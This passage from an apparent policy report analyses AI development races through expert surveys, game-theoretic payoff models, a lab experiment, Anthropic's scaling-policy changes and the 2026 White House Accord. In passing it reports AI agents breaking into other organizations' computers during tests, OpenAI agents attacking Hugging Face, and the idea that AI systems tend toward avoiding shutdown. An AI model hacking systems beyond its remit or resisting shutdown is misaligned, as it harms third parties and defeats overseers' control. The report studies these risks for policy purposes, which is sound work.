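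The two sides also searched for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was what independent testers would find about the ability of AI systems to operate by themselves and avoid shutdown. The answer was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the sides. Much of the rest came from differences in general outlook. The skeptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried participants began their reasoning with the many species that died out after humans arrived.

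The project had only 11 people on each side, and its funder helped pick the worried group, so the exact figures don't deserve much weight. Reformers may find more use in the answers to a broader question, in which the institute asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a major fall in population or very low well-being. The skeptics' median was 30 percent and the worried group's was 40 percent. People who seem deeply divided about one catastrophe may nearly agree about a broader set of harms. Someone who wants a developer to adopt a filter should therefore argue about the harm it prevents, since the need for a filter on Grok, for example, was clear without any view on human extinction.

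Reports from scholars who have taken part in adversarial collaborations are somewhat more hopeful. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent gave more complicated answers. Some in the last group said they had learned when each theory held. Learning of this kind could help an AI developer decide which models need a safeguard, even if its leaders never accept the larger argument.

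Field's survey suggests that some experts who doubt the danger haven't encountered the arguments for it. He emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience and got 111 replies. Their answers clustered around two views, that AI is a controllable tool and that it is an agent people may not be able to control. About 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent thought people generally overstate those risks, and 35 percent thought we can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly.

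The least concerned respondents knew the least about safety research. Of all respondents, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding shutdown. Field takes the link between low concern and low knowledge as a reason to explain the basic concepts first. But it is just as plausible that worrying about AI leads people to read about its dangers. The survey's response rate was 10 percent, so it may also have missed many people who find the subject tiresome.

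*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured how hearing the arguments affected people's views of the danger. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote a book predicting that advanced AI would kill everyone, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard in March 2026. Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if AI companies went largely unimpeded.

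The median answer rose from 50 percent to 70 percent, but that exaggerates the effect. People chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from one range to another. The average rose by 6 percentage points, and 61 percent of people chose the same range both times. Prior knowledge mattered a good deal:

| How much people had heard before | Number of people | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
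|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The 20 percent of experts who lowered their estimates were two people, far too few to support a conclusion. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. They answered the second survey straight after it, when some may have felt pressure to agree, and nobody checked later whether the changes lasted. Soares gave the talk and also co-wrote the study.

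Even so, the pattern is consistent with the Forecasting Research Institute's results. An hour of argument can teach a newcomer something that a person who has thought about the subject for years already knows. Most leaders of AI companies have heard the arguments many times. The arguments might be more persuasive to the product managers and lawyers who decide on particular measures and have never had reason to study the danger. This is still a guess, because none of these projects tested whether a change of belief led a company to adopt a safety measure.

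### The agent incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into other organizations' computers during tests. The targets were real, and the companies had not intended the break-ins. If any events can persuade people who discount laboratory demonstrations, these should have.

The companies did change their public statements. In February, Anthropic had loosened its framework and complained that governments cared more about competitiveness than safety. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that by mid-September, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Elon Musk were all calling for slower AI development. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company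 laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI also said it would not go public in 2026 while its safety work continued. President Donald Trump objected to the calls to slow down, and his White House remained worried about losing the American lead over China.

The incidents seem to have left the president unconvinced, but they didn't have to convince the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, who weren't doubters to begin with. Kestin and Soares recall that both signed a statement in 2023 saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The executives may have raised their estimates of the risk in 2026, or they may have found it easier to act on the same estimates once rivals and the public were paying attention.

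Public pressure would have produced much the same statements as a change of belief. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reason to reassure investors after an embarrassing incident. An Anthropic researcher had also resigned with a dire warning about AI shortly before the leaders spoke. ABC News links the leaders' agreement to that resignation, so it is uncertain which event prompted the agreement. Trump's reaction is no easier to interpret, since he may doubt the danger, or he may accept some of it and consider falling behind China worse.

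Even an expensive step such as putting off a share sale doesn't prove that a company now believes in the danger, because it might just be avoiding a bad time to sell. Actions would be most informative if the company took them before the public knew about an incident, or kept them up after attention had moved on. If it strengthened its safeguards only after journalists called, pressure would be the likelier explanation. Staff could also privately record their estimates of the danger before and after an investigation.

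For someone who wants the safeguards adopted, whether a developer acts from belief or pressure matters mainly over time. A developer that now believes in the danger will probably keep a safeguard after public attention fades, while one that was responding to pressure may drop it or comply only on paper. Outsiders would do well to get a written commitment, with a way to check it, while both motives still favor the safeguard.

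### People who accept the danger and go ahead

Some developers may already believe the danger is real. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky distinguishes people who don't believe in the risks from people who may be comfortable with them. He imagines someone who sees a 10 percent chance of destroying the world and a 10 percent chance of building the most successful business in history, and who would gladly take those odds.

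Karnofsky named no such person, and he has a motive to think they are common. He works for Anthropic and his wife is its president, so he gains if people believe that reckless rivals would race on even if Anthropic stopped. The distinction still matters because someone like this already thinks the danger is high, so a better capability test would give them little new reason to stop. Their decision depends on what they stand to gain and lose, which a penalty or a common rule can change. Presenting evidence to people who are already convinced takes time and can give them an excuse to wait for more.

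A reformer can try to tell whether a decision-maker really doubts the danger by asking, before a test or trial begins, which result would lead the company to adopt the measure. Someone with an honest doubt should be able to name one, though perhaps a demanding one, while someone who already accepts the danger may struggle to because no result would change the plan. The answer should be recorded with a date, since it is easy to find fault with almost any study afterward when the evidence is unclear. If the company still refuses after the agreed result, doubt about the danger was probably not the obstacle.

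## What kind of race developers are in

Developers under race pressure can be in different kinds of race, and a remedy that ends one kind may have no effect on another. Game theorists distinguish these races by asking what each developer would do if it knew what its rivals would do.

### Three payoff tables

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to take a costly precaution or cut corners. Each cell in the tables below shows how good the outcome is for A, then for B. The numbers are made up, and higher is better.

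In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer gains by cutting corners whatever the other does:

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A cuts corners | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If developer B is careful, developer A can win customers from B by cutting corners, which raises A's payoff from 3 to 4. If B cuts corners, A avoids falling behind by doing the same, and gets 2 instead of 1. B faces the same payoffs, so both cut corners and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both were careful.

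In a stag hunt, each developer would be careful if it were sure the other would be. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts:

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A cuts corners | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now has no reason to cut corners if B is careful, but it still doesn't want to be careful alone. With these numbers, A should be careful if it thinks B is more likely than not to be careful. Two developers can get stuck cutting corners here just because neither trusts the other.

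In the last table, B is a willing racer, a developer that would rather race than have everyone slow down. A's numbers are the same as in the stag hunt:

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 2 | 1, 4 |
| A cuts corners | 3, 1 | 2, 3 |

B cuts corners whatever A does, and it prefers a race (3) to both developers being careful (2). A knows this, so it cuts corners too. An outsider sees the two developers behaving identically, though only B wants to cut corners.

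The worked example used earlier shows what separates these cases in money. There, a safety measure saved the developer an expected $100 million and cost $30 million. Let g be the business a developer could win by skipping the measure while its rivals use it. If its rivals are all careful, the developer will be careful too when

p·e·L > c + g

As before, the left side is the expected saving and c is the cost. The developer is in a stag hunt if g is less than $70 million and a prisoner's dilemma if it is more. A developer that puts the chance of harm at 0.5 percent instead of 2 percent expects to save only $25 million. It wouldn't want the measure even if every rival had to use it, so it is a willing racer whose underlying problem is disbelief.

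Assurance here means reliable information that rivals are being careful, with no penalty for those that aren't. It solves only the stag hunt:

| Situation | Assurance | Enforced agreement | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Fails, because each developer gains by cheating | Works if the penalty exceeds the gain from cheating | Works on the same condition |
| Stag hunt | Works | Works, but assurance is simpler | Works, but assurance is simpler |
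| A willing racer | Fails | Fails, because the willing racer has no reason to sign | Works if the law reaches the willing racer and the penalty is large enough |

With the invented numbers, a penalty above 1 stops the cheating in the prisoner's dilemma, but deterring the willing racer takes a penalty above 2. The other developers could also pay the willing racer to sign. With more than two developers, a single willing racer may make the others give up on being careful.

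Writers on AI disagree about which payoff table applies. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the case for racing toward AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people) as a prisoner's dilemma and then disputes it. According to the paper, racing adds to the danger, may bring smaller benefits than its supporters expect, and makes opponents more likely to race. If that is right, some racers are misjudging their own interests, and persuasion might help them more than a treaty. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also rejects the label and lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. Those estimates change the payoffs, so two developers in the same market can reasonably believe they are playing different games.

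### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

Much of the formal work on AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) by Bova, Müller and Harack restates the model and builds on it. In the model, each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's s is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every team with nothing.

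A team's "enmity", e, measures how bad it considers a rival's victory. At 0, the rival's victory is as good as its own, and at 1 it is as bad as the disaster. Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The runner-up could catch up by cutting its safety to s − Δ, but winning would then be worth only s − Δ to it, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The leader can raise its safety until those two amounts are equal, which gives

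s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.4, the winner's safety is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75 percent. With a lead of 0.4, the winner can choose complete safety. Close races are therefore the most dangerous, and extra competitors make them more so.

Armstrong and his coauthors also found that telling teams more about their positions in the race can increase the danger. Developers in a stag hunt need assurance about how careful their rivals are, but news of those rivals' capabilities may make them less careful themselves. Bova and colleagues show that sharing the prize helps, because a team has less reason to fear a rival's victory if it would get something from it. If the winner had to give half its profits to causes that every team valued as much as its own profits, enmity would halve and the winner's safety would double, up to the maximum.

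### Why racing developers go so fast

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how fast developers go. Three identical developers pass through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each divides its computing power among serving customers, research into more capable models, and safety research. Gan fixes the safety share at 5 percent and lets the developers choose the share for capability research. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all three.

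Slowing down gives safety researchers more time to learn before models reach the next level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to whatever danger each level carries. Gan calls the net reduction in danger from one more month of delay the "value of a month" and measures it in cumulative hazard, the monthly risk added up over the whole period.

If one rule set the pace for everyone, the developers would do best to slow down until another month was worth only r, the 0.25 percent a month that they lose by getting their profits later. A developer choosing for itself accepts another month only if the value of that month is at least

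N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

N is the number of developers, κ is how much a month's lead improves a developer's odds of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize. The formula includes two reasons to hurry. The first is that a catastrophe would destroy three companies, but each developer counts only its own loss, so the benefit of delay has to be three times as large before it will wait. That raises the hurdle from 0.25 to 0.75 percent. The second is that a developer that waits alone gives its rivals a better chance at the prize, which adds another 7.5 percentage points. The total is about 8.3 percent, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

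The contest in this calculation isn't extreme. A developer with a one-year lead over two level rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. The results are nevertheless far apart:

| Situation in Gan's baseline | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
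| No contest for first place, but each developer still counts only its own loss | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule that may delay arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and an unlimited common rule when it comes first. But if developers first had to count all the danger that their own research adds, the risk would fall to 33 percent, and removing the contest would then account for only 39 percent of the gap. Neither force has a fixed share of the gap because the two multiply each other. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent.

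A developer that slows down alone achieves little. If it cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That 18-point drop is 27 percent of the reduction when the same limit binds all three. A promise by all three to slow down wouldn't last without enforcement, because each could gain by speeding up again. Gan's developers are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma.

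Safety requirements that don't address speed have a similar weakness. If every developer must spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, racing developers respond by raising capability research to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6 percent. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to 4.1 percent. Most of that drop comes from the rule on speed, which lowers the chance to 5.8 percent without any extra safety spending.

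Gan applied this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits. Audits may make developers spend more on safety or get more safety from what they spend, but each developer still gains as much as before from arriving first, so the race goes on. Gan didn't model auditors with the power to hold back a release. They would limit developers' speed, so the conclusion may not apply to them.

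### How far to trust the numbers

These figures come from an illustrative calibration in a working paper and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which offered them as judgments. He also assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, and then set the strength of the contest to produce that share. So the calibration shows how strong the contest would have to be for developers to race this fast, and what would happen without the contest, but it can't show that they do race this fast.

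The most important assumption is that safety researchers keep learning. If they learned nothing, every extra month would add danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow anyone down. Gan set the rate of learning so that a 12-month pause would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. The 40 percent figure also comes from the AI Futures Project, but for a different policy, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it.

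The 69-month takeoff period also assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do. By the end, each developer would have about 2,900 times as much as it started with, and 0.06 percent of that final supply would be more than its entire original supply. Investors might not pay for such growth while models improved so slowly. The 12-month limit on delay is probably closer to what a government could sustain, but it achieves only about 40 percent of the benefit.

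The 53.6 percent figure probably makes safety requirements look weaker than they are. Developers that spend 75 percent of their computing power on capability research and 25 percent on safety have nothing left for customers. No real company would do that, but Gan's developers can because their payoffs don't include income from customers. If they had to keep serving customers, they couldn't speed up as much.

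The results also depend on the size of the danger. When Gan assumes a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a common rule cuts that risk to 3.8 percent, and the contest accounts for 44 percent of the gap on average instead of 65. A common rule is safer than racing in every case he reports, but this follows almost automatically, because the rule makes the industry take into account dangers that single developers ignore.

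All of Gan's developers also agree about the danger, which leaves out willing racers, but his figures suggest who those might be. At a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, a month of delay at full speed is worth 0.31 percent, barely more than the 0.25 percent lost by waiting, so a developer that put the chance below about 4 percent would see no net benefit in slowing down even if everyone else did. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though not for a takeoff at full speed. A developer with a fairly ordinary estimate of the danger could therefore be close to a willing racer.

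A single developer that wants to race would undo much of the benefit of a common rule. If two developers followed the rule and the third kept racing at 50 percent, Gan's formula for the industry's total hazard would put the chance of catastrophe at about 39 percent, compared with 5.8 percent when all three comply.

### Whether more danger slows the race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. With more firms in the race, each spends a larger share on speed, AGI arrives sooner, and the risk of doom when it arrives is higher. In Gan's baseline, the chance of catastrophe also rises with the number of developers, from 53 percent with two to 81 percent with four.

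The Chicago model also has a critical number of firms, above which they keep racing even though each expects to be worse off if anyone builds AGI. Dziuda told the University of Chicago Harris School (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. If she is right, investing billions of dollars doesn't show that a developer wants a race, and a chief executive who warns about AI while building it isn't necessarily a hypocrite.

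*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, with a model in which no shared catastrophe is large enough to stop the race. But in a model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, which Gan summarizes, a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. The difference probably depends on whether a developer can reduce the danger by slowing down. It can if its own systems are a third of the danger, as in Gan's model, but it can do almost nothing if a rival would release an equally dangerous system anyway. Evidence of greater danger would slow a developer in the first situation but might have no effect on one in the second, even if both believed it completely.

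The models also differ on how rivals respond to restraint. In the Chicago model, a firm that credibly commits to going slower leads its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with the rest of their business and speed up if it is small. His baseline is exactly on the boundary between these two cases, so rivals respond only to a large step toward restraint. Nobody has measured the real prize, so neither model can predict how rivals would respond to a cautious developer.

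### An experiment with 340 players

All of these models assume that developers calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. The players competed in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The company ahead at the end won a prize worth far more than the round payments.

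A winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they found practically no difference (a standardized effect of 0.03, where 0.2 counts as small). Players' scores on a separate test of risk appetite didn't predict their choices either.

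The 10 percent treatment, which the researchers added later, differed from the other two by a standardized effect of about 0.3. According to the paper's text and regressions, people played less safely when the maximum risk was 10 percent, but a figure caption gives the opposite direction.

A rival's behavior was a better predictor. After an opponent chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis. In the type of model they had planned, the figure was 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

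The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter in one model (p = 0.048) and a fifth in another (p = 0.113). In a simpler model that didn't separate cases by the players' previous choices, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play. The experiment doesn't establish that a developer in second place cuts more corners, though that is a reasonable hypothesis.

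The experiment also can't show which race AI developers are in, because the researchers chose the payoffs. Players earned 2 each in a round when both chose Unsafe and 1 each when both chose Safe, so apart from the risk of a setback, they were willing racers. The setback also hurt only the player who caused it, unlike a shared catastrophe. The more useful finding is that many people seemed to copy their opponents even though the game rewarded Unsafe play in every round. If the people who run AI companies do the same, news that a rival is being careful may help even where the payoffs give them no reason to copy that rival.

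### Do developers want to slow down?

Holden Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that the AI race is not a coordination problem. In his view, too many of the people building AI are what this report calls willing racers, who don't want to slow down because they don't believe in the risks or don't mind them. He expected Anthropic's rivals to be delighted if it dropped out, and he thought progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shares his fears left the industry.

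A year later, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies described the situation differently in a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing the automation of AI research across the industry. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Developers in a stag hunt lack common knowledge, and John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary.

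Both sides have conflicts of interest. Karnofsky works for Anthropic, where his wife is president, and his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, put the family's stake in the company in the tens or possibly hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called the concern legitimate and said people shouldn't simply trust him. The signatories also work for AI companies, and Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may support common rules because the rules relieve the pressure on them. But that motive doesn't count against the signatories' account, because a company stuck in a prisoner's dilemma would have the same motive.

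The two accounts differ only about what developers would do if everyone had to slow down together. Karnofsky's thought experiment about Anthropic dropping out can't settle this, because rivals would also keep racing in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by racing no matter what Anthropic does. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause on its own can't settle it either, since a developer in any of the three situations might have done the same.

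The statement is weak evidence against Karnofsky's view. He said he would be embarrassed if it turned out that everyone secretly wanted to slow down, and that he would be very surprised if this were true of Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or AI developers in China. Musk has since joined the public calls for slower development. But it is easy to call for a slowdown, and the employees asked for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown now. Most of them also don't decide how fast their companies develop AI.

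Both accounts may also have been right at different times. Wiblin suggested that in about 2019, when a few companies with worried leaders dominated the field, one company's restraint might have encouraged the others to hold back too, and that newer entrants had since made this less likely. Karnofsky agreed with the direction of the argument but doubted that the effect had ever been large.

A binding offer would be a much better test. Suppose a government or a neutral body asked each developer to commit to a limit on speed that would take effect only if all its serious rivals, including the Chinese ones, made the same commitment, with inspections and a penalty for cheating. A developer that feels trapped in the race has good reason to accept, because the commitment doesn't bind it if the others refuse and gives it the outcome it prefers if they agree, while a developer that wants to race has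 good reason to refuse. Karnofsky would be wrong if Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers accepted, and right if several of them refused even after the negotiators had settled their objections to the inspections. Making the same offer with inspections but no penalty would then help to distinguish a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma.

A developer that wants to race might still agree to common rules, hoping that another developer would refuse and take the blame. Its preference would be harder to hide once a law that bound it and all its rivals equally was close to passing. A developer that praises common rules in public but pays lobbyists to defeat such a law probably wants to race.

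## Voluntary agreements and legal duties against race pressure

Whether a voluntary agreement or a mandate can relieve race pressure depends on four questions:

1. Does the rule bind every serious rival?
2. Can anyone outside the company see a breach?
3. Does a breach cost the company more than it gains?
4. Does the rule limit the thing the rivals compete on?

The worked example shows how detection and punishment fit together. Once every rival used the safety measure, it was worth $70 million to the developer. Suppose the developer could win $150 million of business by secretly skipping the measure while its rivals kept to it. Cheating would leave it $80 million better off, so it would comply only if

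d·F > $80 million

Here d is the chance that someone catches and punishes the breach, and F is what the company loses when it is punished. A fine of $100 million isn't enough if inspectors catch only half of all breaches, because the expected penalty is then $50 million. Under a voluntary agreement, F is the business, recruits and investment that the company loses if the breach becomes public, which can hurt it more than a small fine.

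A rule can do well on the first three questions without slowing any developer down. In Gan's model, for example, audits do not reduce what each developer gains by arriving first.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause development and deployment if its models reached a new level of danger before it had the safeguards for that level. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organization GovAI by Williams and Freund.

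On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer implies it would pause. It described a collective-action problem in which the risk of catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do. Anthropic argued that if it stopped to build safeguards while the others carried on, less responsible companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

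After the change, Anthropic still promises to keep its current protections against people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. It moved more expensive measures, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards and could weaken them if competitors didn't match them, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do so too or if it has a clear lead.

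Before he changed this policy, Karnofsky had described such policies as provisional. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) compared them to the first version of a product, which a company tries out, finds fault with and improves. He defended the 2026 change on similar grounds, arguing that nobody yet knows enough to choose binding commitments well, so a company that makes them will come to regret some. He also thought that sufficient regulation was unlikely and that nobody could yet reach the very highest level of security. A company that had promised to reach that level before going further would therefore have committed itself to an open-ended pause.

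Critics reply that a promise the company can revise at will was never a commitment. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, collects evidence that Anthropic's staff had presented the policy as a commitment. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a skeptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out.

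Both sides can cite the old text because it had an escape clause, which at first covered only an extreme emergency. A later version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Zvi objects that the new policy allows Anthropic to go first, while the old one only allowed it to follow a reckless rival.

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. Williams and Freund had always doubted that the company would pause, and they prefer an open retreat to a promise nobody intends to keep. But they worry that other companies will treat the change as permission to weaken their own policies without offering anything in return.

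The critics have the better argument about the value of a promise like this. Anthropic could rewrite the promise before it took effect, so F was little more than the harm from bad publicity. Anthropic seems to have been able to bear that harm. Nine months later, it raised $81.3 billion in the largest share offering in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), though investors may have cared about many other things.

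The promise also bound no rivals and would have limited what the companies compete on, so it was about as hard to keep as a promise can be. A reformer dealing with a single company should therefore ask for measures with a small r, or for a promise that openly depends on what named rivals do. A conditional promise is easier to keep, but it may be empty. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical newsletter piece from Tech Trenches, says a pledge that applies only if every rival joins never has to be kept, because at least one rival will always refuse.

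### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the work. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

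For two months, the accord had no public timetable that an outsider could check. On December 3, administration officials met the six companies and agreed on dates, which CNA (2026) lists from a White House statement:

| Deadline | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including checks that models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways |
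| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance |

The wording is weakest for the board review, which the companies "will aim to" hold by that date.

The accord's best feature is that it covers Meta and Elon Musk's company, two companies whose leaders Karnofsky doubted would ever want to slow down. But it has no Chinese signatory, and Mistral hasn't signed either. Nvidia mainly sells chips to the others, so its signature does little to reassure a developer worried about losing customers.

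Outsiders will be able to see whether each company has hired an auditor, but they may not see the auditor's findings, because none of the milestones on CNA's list requires publication and the body that reviews compliance is part of the company's own board. A breach would carry no legal penalty. The administration could punish a company informally, for example by withholding government contracts, but a signatory can't know in advance whether it would. The companies compete on speed, and the accord doesn't limit how fast anyone trains or releases models.

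Auditing could still help companies in a stag hunt, but only if they learned something from one another's audits. If an auditor reports privately to each board, the companies learn nothing about each other.

A stronger agreement would make the companies slow down together. *Coordinated Pausing*, also from GovAI, describes a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research, the other developers are told and pause related work, and they all resume only after they have put adequate precautions in place. In the paper's different versions, the pause is purely voluntary and backed by public pressure, or it is enforced through an agreement between developers, a single auditor for all of them, or a legal requirement.

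Competition law is an obstacle to agreements that companies make without a government. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products can look like a cartel, whatever their reasons. The risk is real enough that the lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) wrote a guide to reducing it, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. Companies can share a testing method fairly easily. Because an agreement on development speed restricts what they compete on, it would do the most to reduce race pressure and is also the most likely to need a government's approval.

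### Anthropic slows down alone

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic would unilaterally let in outside evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law was an obstacle. Finally, the United States and its allies would seek an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone could verify it.

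Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now considers current models excellent subjects for safety research and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In Gan's terms, he believes the value of a month has risen. He also said the matter was urgent because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face.

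On November 30, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and asked for federal law. The same day, Anthropic disclosed that it had postponed pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, for its next major system. It moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's security and alignment. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Amodei said no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if the work isn't good enough by January. Smaller research projects continued, UA.News notes, and will make up for part of the lost time. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety-related work, and more than 100 others are to follow.

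Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the pause had happened, since outsiders never saw the original date and will not see training begin. The company's prospectus for investors, filed on October 26, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, so the decision predated the essay. Anthropic had also released new models three weeks before the announcement, so the delay had not yet held back a product.

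The prospectus is also evidence of a delay, because a false statement in one exposes a company to legal action. Tech Trenches therefore accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. Securities law gave d and F real values for a claim that nobody could otherwise check. But it punishes only a false account of the delay, and Anthropic can still end the delay whenever it likes.

Another of Anthropic's experiments gives a rough idea of how much race pressure matters. For 14 days after it finishes training a new frontier model, Anthropic won't use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. The law that Amodei wants would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer. The wait Anthropic accepts alone is therefore roughly a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it would accept alongside its rivals. Some of that difference may reflect caution with a new procedure,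 since the company may lengthen the period later. Still, the comparison is more informative than a speech about competition, and a reformer could ask any developer how long it would wait alone and how long it would wait if its rivals had to do the same.

Amodei argues that one company's restraint can spread without a law. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". This effect makes r smaller in the adoption condition, because a company that takes the precaution alone gains some recruits, which helps offset the customers it loses.

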